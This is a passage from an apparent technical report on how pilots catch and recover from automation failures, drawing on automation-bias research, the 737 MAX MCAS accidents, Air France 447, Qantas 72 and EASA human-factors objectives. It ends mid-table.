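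Experiencing a failure appears to have a stronger effect than either practice or instruction. In one experiment on how automation bias develops, failures of the aid affected people's later behaviour more than a run of correct outputs did. Earlier research had found that experiencing a failure during training changes how people perform with automation afterwards, though none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training. For a controller's assistant, this would mean simulator sessions in which some of the advice is wrong and nothing on the screen shows this. It is unclear whether the effect lasts, because an experiment of a few hours is little evidence of how a pilot will perform six months after last seeing the system fail in a simulator.

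Varying the automation's reliability also improved detection in the 1993 experiment, but no operator would make an approved system worse every 10 minutes to keep its users alert. Designers could instead tell users when a system's actual reliability changes, for example when an image-based landing aid enters haze. This works only if the system or its monitor can detect that conditions have become harder.

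Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this relationship afterwards by comparing groups to which they had not assigned the pilots, so it may be that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more. An airline that announced a new accountability policy would be doing something closer to the intervention that had no significant effect.

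### First failures and averages

Researchers distinguish between the first failure a person encounters and later ones because the first comes after the automation has always worked. After that, the person knows the automation can be wrong and may watch it more closely. Averaging results over many failures can hide this difference.

Suppose each participant in an experiment meets ten silent failures. If 60% miss the first and 10% miss each of the others, the average miss rate is 15%. The researchers could report that figure accurately, but an applicant who used it for h would understate the risk from a first failure by a factor of four.

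A pilot's first silent failure in service may be the only one. The hazard calculation uses a rate of one wrong output in 10,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would encounter one about every 12.5 years. If a monitor caught 90% of them, the pilot would encounter an unannounced one about every 125 years. Almost every silent failure would be the first for the person who had to notice it, so averages over repeated failures become less useful as systems become more reliable.

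### Newer research and machine learning

The experiments that established complacency and automation bias used conventional automation. In most of them, anyone who looked in the right place could see that something was wrong. A trained model can fail less visibly, as the wrong climb advice shows, so even an operator paying full attention could miss the failure. Where such failures are common, miss rates from the older experiments are more likely to be too low than too high.

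Recent studies of automation often measure something related to failure detection rather than detection itself. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared workload under two levels of automation in a simulated emergency procedure at a nuclear plant. The support was a computer-based procedure, with no mention of a learned model. Lower workload might give people more time to check the automation or encourage them to stop checking, so it cannot be used as a measure of detection.

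Research on driving has a similar limit. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine studies that disagreed on whether drivers looked away from the road markedly more when the automation was on. Cars with such systems may use machine learning to interpret camera images, but the meta-analysis covers partial automation in general and does not isolate the effect of machine learning. Looking away from the road also makes a driver more likely to miss a failure, but it does not show that the driver missed one.

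*AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), states that people cannot effectively overcome the limits of AI when they are out of the loop. The experiments do not support this as a general rule, since people do catch some failures, and variation and training both affect how many. The society's advice to test the person and the AI together is easier to defend. Such testing would also fill the gap that EASA's error objectives leave on over-reliance.

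### From a laboratory rate to a crew in service

A miss rate measured in a laboratory may be higher or lower than an airline crew's. It may be higher because students have little training or stake in the outcome. Pilots also have sources of information that a desktop simulation leaves out, such as the view from the window, the motion of the aircraft and other people on the radio. But the laboratory rate may be lower because participants know researchers are watching them and encounter failures within minutes, whereas a crew might go years without one.

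In the experiments that trained people to verify the automation, the best predictors of pilots' performance were the importance of the event and their performance on a control flight without the experimental conditions. A single miss rate for pilots averages over both factors. A crew that would quickly notice a wrong altitude might overlook a wrong radio frequency, so an applicant needs a rate for the particular failure in its safety assessment.

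Adding a second pilot helps less than it would if the two missed failures independently, because they look at the same displays, have the same history with the automation and hear each other's explanations. Suppose each pilot misses half of all silent failures. If their misses were independent, the crew would miss a quarter of the failures. If the second pilot instead misses 90% of the failures that the first has missed, the crew misses 45%.

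In experiments with crews, automation bias persisted, as it had when people worked alone, and so did the false memories after the engine-fire message. EASA's benchmark under HF-27, the effectiveness of two human team members, may therefore be lower than it sounds for this type of error, and an applicant would have to measure it.

Measuring how often crews miss their first silent failure takes many crews. To show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than one in ten, an applicant would need 29 crews and no misses. For one in a hundred, it would need 299 crews, again with no misses. Giving each crew several failures would not reduce these numbers, because only the first failure each crew meets would count.

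## Boeing 737 MAX: what certification assumed about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The trim function involved was conventional software, with no machine learning, but the case matters here because the function's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise a failure and counter it. In the hazard calculation's terms, Boeing treated a, the probability that a person receives the cues and still fails to act, as close to zero.

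### One sensor, many symptoms

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes the MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

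MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS needed a high reading from only one of them. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the high reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

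Boeing first intended MCAS for higher speeds and later extended it to lower ones. The Ethiopian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, dates this revision to March 2016. The revision allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, compared with 0.65 degrees at high speed. At 0.27 degrees per second, the larger movement took about nine seconds.

The same sensor supplied other systems, so one false reading produced several symptoms. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings then differed from the first officer's, which triggered the alerts IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE. None of these alerts indicated a trim problem, and MCAS did not activate until the crew retracted the flaps. By then the pilots were dealing with what looked like a stall or an airspeed problem.

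### Lion Air: a recovery and a crash

The first crash involved a Lion Air aircraft whose left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Mechanics had installed that sensor before the previous flight, a day earlier. On that earlier flight, according to the NTSB's account of the preliminary findings, the stick shaker ran from take-off to landing. After the crew raised the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew countered with electric trim, but the nose-down movement recurred several times before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself.

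The captain then used the two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. He reconnected the motor, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected the motor again. The crew completed three checklists and flew the rest of the way turning the trim wheel by hand.

This crew recovered, but only after several activations. They also had a useful piece of evidence, because reconnecting the motor showed that it was the source of the trouble. After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the control-feel system. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes the written defect entry as incomplete, and the sensor stayed on the aircraft. (KNKT is Indonesia's accident investigation agency.)

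Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with the same aircraft but a different crew. The stick shaker activated again and the instrument readings disagreed as before, so the crew asked a controller to confirm their altitude and speed. After two MCAS activations they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS with no indication in the cockpit. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off with 189 people on board.

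Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, Euronews (2019) reported. They also found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. Because MCAS was, in KNKT's word, "undisclosed", the crew had to infer from the movements of a trim wheel that an automatic function existed.

### Ethiopian 302: five minutes

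On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a revision of the MAX flight manual. The revision added a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser: hold the column, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, set the cutout switches, and trim by hand. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 flew on 10 March 2019, after the FAA had issued this warning.

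The most detailed record of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 is the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB). The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer had 361 hours in total. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

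| Minutes and seconds after the stick shaker started | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:12 | The captain makes the first of two failed attempts to engage the autopilot |
| 0:39 | The autopilot engages, then lowers the nose because of a false minimum speed |
| 1:12 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 1:16 | MCAS activates for nine seconds |
| 1:38 | MCAS activates again; the captain counters with electric trim |
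| 1:54 | The crew sets the cutout switches |
| 2:37 | An overspeed warning starts and continues to the end |
| 3:03 | The first officer offers to trim by hand, then finds that it does not work |
| 4:27 | The crew has switched the trim motor back on, and tries the autopilot again |
| 4:37 | MCAS activates for the last time |
| 5:00 | The recording ends |

The crew used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the stabiliser was at 2.3 units on the trim scale, down from 4.6 beforehand, because the captain had reversed the second activation but hardly any of the first. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the electric trim he needed to correct the rest. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms).

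The alerts also contradicted each other. For more than two minutes, the stick shaker indicated that the aircraft was too slow while the overspeed warning correctly indicated that it was too fast.

One of the failures triggered no alert. The flight management computer detected that the left and right airspeed readings disagreed and stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle. The only sign was that a small display still read "ARM" when pilots would normally expect it to change to "N1". The engines stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft kept accelerating. Someone in a quiet simulator might notice that the label hadn't changed, but this crew was dealing with a vibrating control column and ground-proximity warnings.

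### What Boeing assumed and tested

Boeing told the NTSB that, following FAA guidance, it made these assumptions about pilots when it assessed MCAS:

- They would readily recognise an uncommanded input and could override it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by trimming again or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
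- They would follow the emergency steps they had memorised in training.

The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on its investigation of the MAX gives the assumed pilot response time as four seconds. It also describes a 2012 Boeing simulator session in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to uncommanded MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

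At the rate and limit of MCAS as Boeing delivered it, a pilot who stops the stabiliser after four seconds has about 1.1 degrees to undo. After 10 seconds, MCAS has already moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees. The pilot has more than twice as much to correct, against heavier forces, and has only five seconds after releasing the switches before MCAS activates again.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have produced. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and watch the nose drop. Boeing explained that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. It therefore did not simulate a false sensor reading, and the pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker or with speed or altitude disagreements.

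That choice removed the hardest part of the task, because the moving stabiliser was the only thing wrong in the simulator and the right procedure was fairly obvious. In the accidents, the stabiliser moved after several other problems had appeared, each with its own checklist. The test has the same weakness as the experiments in which monitoring was a person's only task.

Based on its assumptions, Boeing classified uncommanded MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It repeated the pilot evaluation after the 2016 revision and kept the same class.

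A hypothetical example shows how much depended on this assumption. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and a crew that responds too slowly loses the aircraft. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures would then allow crews to respond too slowly in no more than one case in 10,000. To show that with 95% confidence, Boeing would have needed to test about 30,000 crews without a failure. No manufacturer could run such a trial, so the only practical answer to a hazard this severe is a design that depends less heavily on the crew.

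In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. Pilots responded differently from what Boeing had assumed on all three flights, the two that crashed and the one that landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail to respond as assumed, but they are enough to make a rate near zero implausible.

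### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The Ethiopian report attributes the second crash to MCAS alone, as Flightradar24 notes. Its ten contributing factors concern design flaws and Boeing's wrong assumptions about pilots, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. American and French investigators took part in the inquiry and broadly agreed about MCAS, but thought the report neglected the crew. Ethiopia did not append their final comments to the report, so the investigators published them separately. The NTSB explains its decision to do so in NTSB (2022).

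France's investigation bureau, the BEA, gives the fuller criticism in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. Much of it concerns the 76 seconds before MCAS first activated. When the stick shaker started, the crew should have disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle from memory. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and nobody reduced thrust. Neither pilot mentioned the IAS DISAGREE message, which appeared after about five seconds, so the BEA thinks they probably never saw it. It also found that the pilots discussed very little, and suggests that events had overwhelmed the inexperienced first officer.

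The BEA adds that the captain used too little electric trim. Pilots in later simulator sessions found it instinctive to use as much as they needed, but they presumably knew which accident they were studying, which weakens this evidence. The BEA makes a stronger point about thrust, arguing that excessive speed, combined with insufficient trim, made the forces on both the column and the manual trim wheel unmanageable. This would explain why trimming by hand did not work in Ethiopia, although it had worked for the crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed.

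How well the airline prepared its pilots is also disputed. NTSB (2023) points out that operators had information about MCAS four months before the crash. But Ethiopian Airlines distributed it only through an electronic document system, and the BEA says this gave the airline no way to check whether pilots had read and understood it. Sending pilots an instruction this way is a poor basis for assuming they will respond within seconds.

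The parties also disagree about why the sensor gave a false reading. The NTSB and BEA believe that a foreign object, most likely a bird, struck it. The Ethiopian investigators point to earlier electrical and flight-control faults on the aircraft that a bird strike could not explain. Either way, MCAS acted on the false reading.

For certification, the two accounts of the crew conflict less than they seem to. If the BEA is right, a licensed crew under stress omitted steps they had memorised, which is evidence against Boeing's fourth assumption. But leaving the crew out is still a weakness of the Ethiopian report, because redesigning MCAS does not prevent a broken sensor from setting off a false stall warning and corrupting the airspeed display. The next crew to face those problems will need the skills the BEA found lacking.

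### The seven recommendations

The NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA:

- **A-19-10:** require Boeing to consider the effect of all possible alerts wherever its MAX assessments assumed an immediate, correct response, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
- **A-19-11:** require the same for all other transport aircraft with US type certificates.
- **A-19-12:** notify other regulators, including EASA, and encourage them to check their own processes.
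- **A-19-13:** develop robust tools and methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
- **A-19-14:** write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows.
- **A-19-15:** develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly which failure comes first.
- **A-19-16:** require such tools on transport aircraft.

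The fourth is the most fundamental, because without an accepted method a manufacturer can only replace one judgement about pilots with another. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that had already found that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design, and had called for better methods of validating responses to failures.

### What has changed

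Boeing first changed the aircraft, redesigning MCAS so that it operates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. According to EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, the agency's own assessment was entirely independent and soon extended beyond MCAS.

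In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For significant changes to an existing transport aircraft, it calls for safety assessments that consider "realistic pilot response times", and for manufacturers to give the FAA the data and assumptions behind them. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew. Both the assessment and disclosure provisions would have applied to MCAS.

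The Act also barred the FAA from certifying any transport aircraft after December 2022 unless it had a modern crew alerting system. Congress later exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting certification. In return, it required an additional source of angle-of-attack data across the MAX fleet and a way for crews to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The dates for these changes depend on when the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version.

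The MCAS redesign, the Act and the FAA's revised rule on system safety assessments for transport aircraft, published in August 2024, are complete. The work on pilots is less clearly finished. The 2024 rule does not specify how many crews a manufacturer must test, how to surprise them or which alerts to include, and any response to NTSB recommendations A-19-13 and A-19-14 would have to settle these details. The equipment added to the MAX also falls short of A-19-16, which covers diagnostic tools for all transport aircraft. Applicants should check the NTSB's current status for these recommendations before citing any method as accepted.

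### Applying HF-31 to HF-33

EASA's objectives did not exist when Boeing designed MCAS, and they would not cover it today because MCAS contains no AI. It is still useful to ask what they would have required. MCAS worked as Boeing designed it, so the closest match among the conditions in HF-06 is a function that could work but has unreliable information.

HF-31, on diagnosis, would have helped most. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor showed an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, which no airliner reaches in a normal climb, so a simple range check would have identified that sensor as faulty. The Lion Air reading was less obviously false, so the system would have needed a third source, such as an estimate from the aircraft's speed and motion.

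Boeing intended the MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the angle of attack sensors. According to the House Transportation Committee, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Even a working alert would have met only part of HF-31, which also covers the effect on the system's output. A better message would have been "Left angle of attack false: ignore stall warning, automatic trim may lower nose". Such a message is close to what the NTSB wanted from diagnostic tools.

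HF-32 would have been harder to meet, because the right solution changed during the flight. Before the first activation, leaving the flaps extended would have kept MCAS off. During the activations, the crew needed to restore the trim electrically and only then use the cutout switches. Once they had cut out the motor at high speed with the stabiliser far out of position, they needed to reduce thrust before the trim wheel could be of much use. It would have been hard to cover all three stages in a fixed checklist. A system that proposed "set cutout switches" without checking the stabiliser's position could have led the crew into the same situation, with the motor cut out and the stabiliser still far out of position.

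HF-33 fits this case worst, because the system would wait for the pilot's confirmation. If MCAS kept trimming during the wait, a five-second delay would add another 1.35 degrees of trim. Stopping the movement first and requiring confirmation before restarting it would be safer. Boeing's redesign goes further by preventing MCAS from starting when the two sensors disagree.

The remedy must also rely on a part of the aircraft that the fault does not affect. The Ethiopian captain turned to the autopilot, but the left autopilot used data from the same broken sensor. It calculated a far too high minimum speed and lowered the nose to reach it. A system that proposed "engage autopilot" under HF-32 and engaged it under HF-33 would have met the wording of both objectives and made the situation worse.

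Even with a correct message and a sound remedy, a crew facing the original MCAS would have had to act quickly. They would have had to read the message while the stick shaker was active, believe it rather than the stall warning, and correct the trim before the next activation. Meeting HF-31 to HF-33 could have shortened the 38 seconds that the Ethiopian crew took to reach the cutout switches, but it would not have shown that an ordinary crew could reach them in four seconds.

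## Recovering after the autopilot disconnects: Air France 447 and Qantas 72

When a system signals its own failure, the person alerted still has to notice the alert, diagnose the problem, choose a response and carry it out, which in a cockpit means flying the aircraft. Failure at any step adds to a, the probability in the hazard calculation that someone receives an alert and fails to act on it. On two Airbus A330 flights less than eight months apart, the air data went wrong in cruise and the autopilot disconnected. The Qantas 72 crew landed about an hour later, while the Air France 447 crew stalled a flyable aircraft in less than a minute and never recovered from the stall. Both aircraft used conventional automation, without machine learning.

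### Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. During the flight, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring had 6,547. About eight minutes after the captain left, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate airspeed. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), such a blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

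The A330's flight control computers compare its three airspeed readings and check for a fall of more than 30 knots in one second. If the readings fail these checks, the computers change the control law, the set of rules that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In "normal law", the computers keep the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. "Alternate law" removes that protection and leaves only a stall warning.

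| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The control law changes; the pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds for about a second, then again briefly at 0:08 |
| 0:11 | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions alternate law |
| 0:31 | The left airspeed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 0:44 | The pilot has brought the nose down to about 6 degrees and controlled the roll |
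| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds; the pilot selects full thrust and pulls up |
| About 1:00 | All three airspeeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 1:37 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4:23 | The recording ends at impact |

The left airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds of the emergency without the pilot's inputs, and the simulated aircraft rolled gradually to the left but changed little in pitch and altitude. For the first half minute or so, holding the nose steady and the wings level would have been enough.

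### What the crew could see

The monitoring pilot identified the loss of airspeed within 11 seconds. He soon saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. He also read out messages from the ECAM, a central screen that lists failures and usually the actions to take, but the BEA describes his reading as disorganised. The screen shows seven lines at a time, and pilots must clear the first messages to see any that do not fit.

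The messages he read out reported effects, the autothrust disconnection and the change of control law. The crew had to work out the cause that linked them, which was unreliable airspeed from blocked probes. Yet the computers had information close to that diagnosis, since the check that changed the control law was called "PITOT PROBE" monitoring.

The pilots had to think of the unreliable-airspeed procedure themselves because ECAM did not display it. Air France had split the manufacturer's procedure in two. Pilots were to perform the emergency part from memory only if the false speeds dangerously affected the flight, so they had to judge the danger before they knew which part to use. Both co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but they did not connect the situation with the procedure.

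Other cues were misleading. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times. When it returned, it was set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute and later for 1,400, and it still displayed the second setting as the aircraft began to fall. An arrow on the speed display probably also indicated acceleration around the time the stall warning started, because its calculation reacted to the sudden return of a correct speed reading. Pilots learn to treat excessive speed as a serious danger, so the arrow could make pulling up seem sensible. The recorders cannot show which of these cues the pilot followed.

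The stall warning on Air France 447 was correct, but its logic made it hard to trust. When all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silences the warning. This prevents false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors, but here it silenced the warning while the aircraft was deeply stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the airspeeds became valid and the warning sounded again. To a pilot who did not know about the 60-knot limit, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall.

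### Qantas 72: wrong data that the computers accepted

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which supply other systems with data such as speed, altitude and angle of attack, began to send short bursts of false values (*In-flight upset*, 2011). The autopilot soon disconnected, and the crew received many warnings and cautions, most of them spurious.

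Two minutes after the first false values, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down. ATSB (2009) also reports a second uncommanded pitch-down. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. ATSB's *Aviation Occurrence Investigation AO-2008-070 Final, A333 In-flight upset* records that the crew declared an urgent situation, upgraded it to an emergency once they learned how many people were hurt, and diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia, where they landed about an hour later.

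| | Air France 447 | Qantas 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising altitude | 35,000 feet | 37,000 feet |
| Fault | Several airspeeds false for up to about a minute | One of three data units sent false values intermittently |
| Computers' response | Changed the control law and withdrew stall protection | Acted on false values and lowered the nose |
| Workload | Hand-flying in cloud at night, with the captain out of the cockpit and several messages on the screen | Sudden dives, injured passengers and a stream of mostly spurious messages |
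| Main cues | A false airspeed, contradictory steering cues and a stall warning that came and went | The nose dropped without a command |
| What the crew had to work out | That the speeds were unreliable, and later that the aircraft had stalled | That the aircraft was diving and needed to return to level flight |
| Outcome | 228 deaths | Landing at Learmonth |

The Qantas pilots could stop the dive without understanding the fault, and they are unlikely to have known its full cause, since the investigators' final report came out more than three years later. The movement of the aircraft made the first response fairly obvious, and two of the three data units were still working normally. The right response was less obvious on Air France 447. To recover from the stall, the pilots had to lower the nose when the aircraft was already falling, full thrust was selected and, at times, there was no stall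 warning.

The comparison is therefore a poor measure of the two crews' skill and is more useful for understanding how the kind of failure affects recovery. Pilots can recover without a diagnosis when the aircraft's behaviour makes the right action clear, but when the cues conflict, they need either a diagnosis or a rehearsed action that is safe whatever the cause.

### The crews who kept control

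One crash cannot show how often crews cope when they lose airspeed readings in cruise. As a partial comparison, the BEA studied 13 other such events on A330s and A340s from five airlines. Four of the events were on Air France flights. In all 13, the aircraft was flying in turbulence between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, and the autopilot disconnected by itself.

All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which they can fly safely. Apart from deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. One aircraft's airspeed reading was continuously invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds, so these were not all milder failures. Most crews concentrated on flying, holding a cruise attitude or descending for more margin.

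The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, or even the steps they were supposed to have memorized. Four crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed. On seven flights the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event, and on two of those the two airspeeds it used matched but were wrong.

Statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of which are also among the 13, help explain this. Some pilots found it hard to choose a procedure among so many warnings. Others thought the procedure did not apply because Air France had titled it "IAS douteuse" (doubtful airspeed), and they were certain the speed was wrong. Crews noticed the stall warning, but many considered it inconsistent with the situation. It had sounded on nine of the 13 flights, and the BEA could explain every activation by the lower margins at cruising speed in turbulence.

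In 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on a TAM A330. Both pilots then pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the stall warning sounded several times. Unlike the Air France pilot, they pushed the nose down hard each time it sounded, and they recovered with the altitude varying by less than 600 feet.

There are too few events to establish that a is low. Even with no loss of control in 13 events, the true rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The sample is also biased, because the BEA included only events for which it had a crew report, which excludes crashes that killed the crew. That bias probably matters less than it seems to, since another fatal airliner crash of this kind would almost certainly have been noticed. The larger gap is the unknown number of crews who briefly lost their airspeed readings, handled it and never filed a report that reached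 the investigators.

The 13 flights also involved only one kind of malfunction. An applicant who wants a value of a for another alert would need to use recorded flight data or cockpit observers to find out how often that alert occurs in normal service and what crews do next. Counting only cases that led to an incident report would make crews look worse than they are. It would also be misleading to count every safe landing as a correct response, since none of these 13 crews used the procedure.

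### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different reactions, though pilots often use the words interchangeably when describing such events. Startle is a mainly physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. A gauge that slowly drifts to an impossible value can surprise a pilot without startling them, and a loud alarm can startle even a pilot who expected it.

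Startle and surprise interfere with recovery in different ways. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, by Landman, Groen and colleagues, proposes a model that covers both. Startle quickly raises stress, which can impair the pilot's thinking and control of the aircraft. Surprise forces the pilot to replace one understanding of the situation, or "frame", with another before a learned procedure comes to mind. Under stress, this takes more effort and the pilot may settle on the wrong frame.

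Landman and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested how surprise affected the ability of 20 airline pilots to recover from a stall. The pilots averaged almost 7,000 flying hours. Shortly before the test, they all practised recovering from upsets, including four kinds of stall. Each pilot then met the same stall twice. One time, the researchers told the pilot that it would happen as the aircraft crossed a landmark. The other time, they said that a new part of the experiment, on spatial disorientation, had begun, and triggered the stall while the pilot was looking away from the instruments to rate their motion sickness. Half the pilots got the surprise first and half got it second.

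The researchers scored each recovery on four criteria: switching off the autothrottle early, starting by pushing the nose down, not pulling up too hard or too soon, and using the pitch trim. When surprised only minutes after practice, no pilot met more criteria than before. Six met the same number, six met one fewer, three met two fewer and five met three fewer, an average loss of 1.35.

All 20 pilots still recovered without exceeding a critical safety limit, so surprise made their technique worse but did not make them lose control. They reported more surprise and startle in the unexpected stall but not significantly more anxiety, and an emergency in service could be far more stressful. The pilots were also looking away only in the surprise condition, so the experiment cannot show how much surprise and distraction each contributed.

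Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) had earlier tested airline pilots on abnormal events, presented both as rehearsed in training and in an unrehearsed form. According to Landman and colleagues, surprised pilots took longer to respond and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had actually been surprised, which is one reason Landman and colleagues ran their later experiment. The results of the two experiments agree, and they are directly relevant to Air France 447, where recent simulator practice had not helped the crew recognise the problem at night over the Atlantic.

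### Which skills fade

A pilot may also fail to recover because they have forgotten how. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this in a full simulator with 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and the researchers scored departures of more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

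Their hand-flying was somewhat rusty, but all 16 could still handle the basics. During the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed assignments with the autopilot on and 11 of 48 when they flew by hand with the flight director. They almost never left the assigned course. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, and most had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one completed that task without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.

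The researchers then introduced three instrument failures and disabled the warnings that would normally announce them.

| What the pilots did | Slow altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
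| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or approached a stall | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The last column is the most worrying because almost all the pilots diagnosed the false airspeed, but almost all also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. The diagnosis either came too late or did not lead to the right action. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings, and the other half had four to 13.

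The second pilot was a member of the research team who offered no advice, which made the test harder than real life, but people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, which made it easier. With 16 pilots, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between noticing a problem and dealing with it is large.

Ordinary practice may not close that gap. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better in any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. They also asked pilots at intervals during the session what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts wandered more had more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (correlation 0.76). This fits the idea that pilots lose diagnostic skill when they stop following what the automation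 does, but doesn't prove it, because pilots who are poor at diagnosis might also be more prone to wandering thoughts.

Varied training looks more promising. In later simulator research, pilots who had trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios transferred their skills better to an unexpected situation. Airlines have also adopted methods for steadying pilots after a shock. In *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten people about one such method. Interviews can show whether pilots find a method useful, but an applicant would need simulator results to claim that it works.

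### Which steps HF-31 to HF-33 cover

| Step | Evidence | Assessment | Closest EASA objective |
|---|---|---|---|
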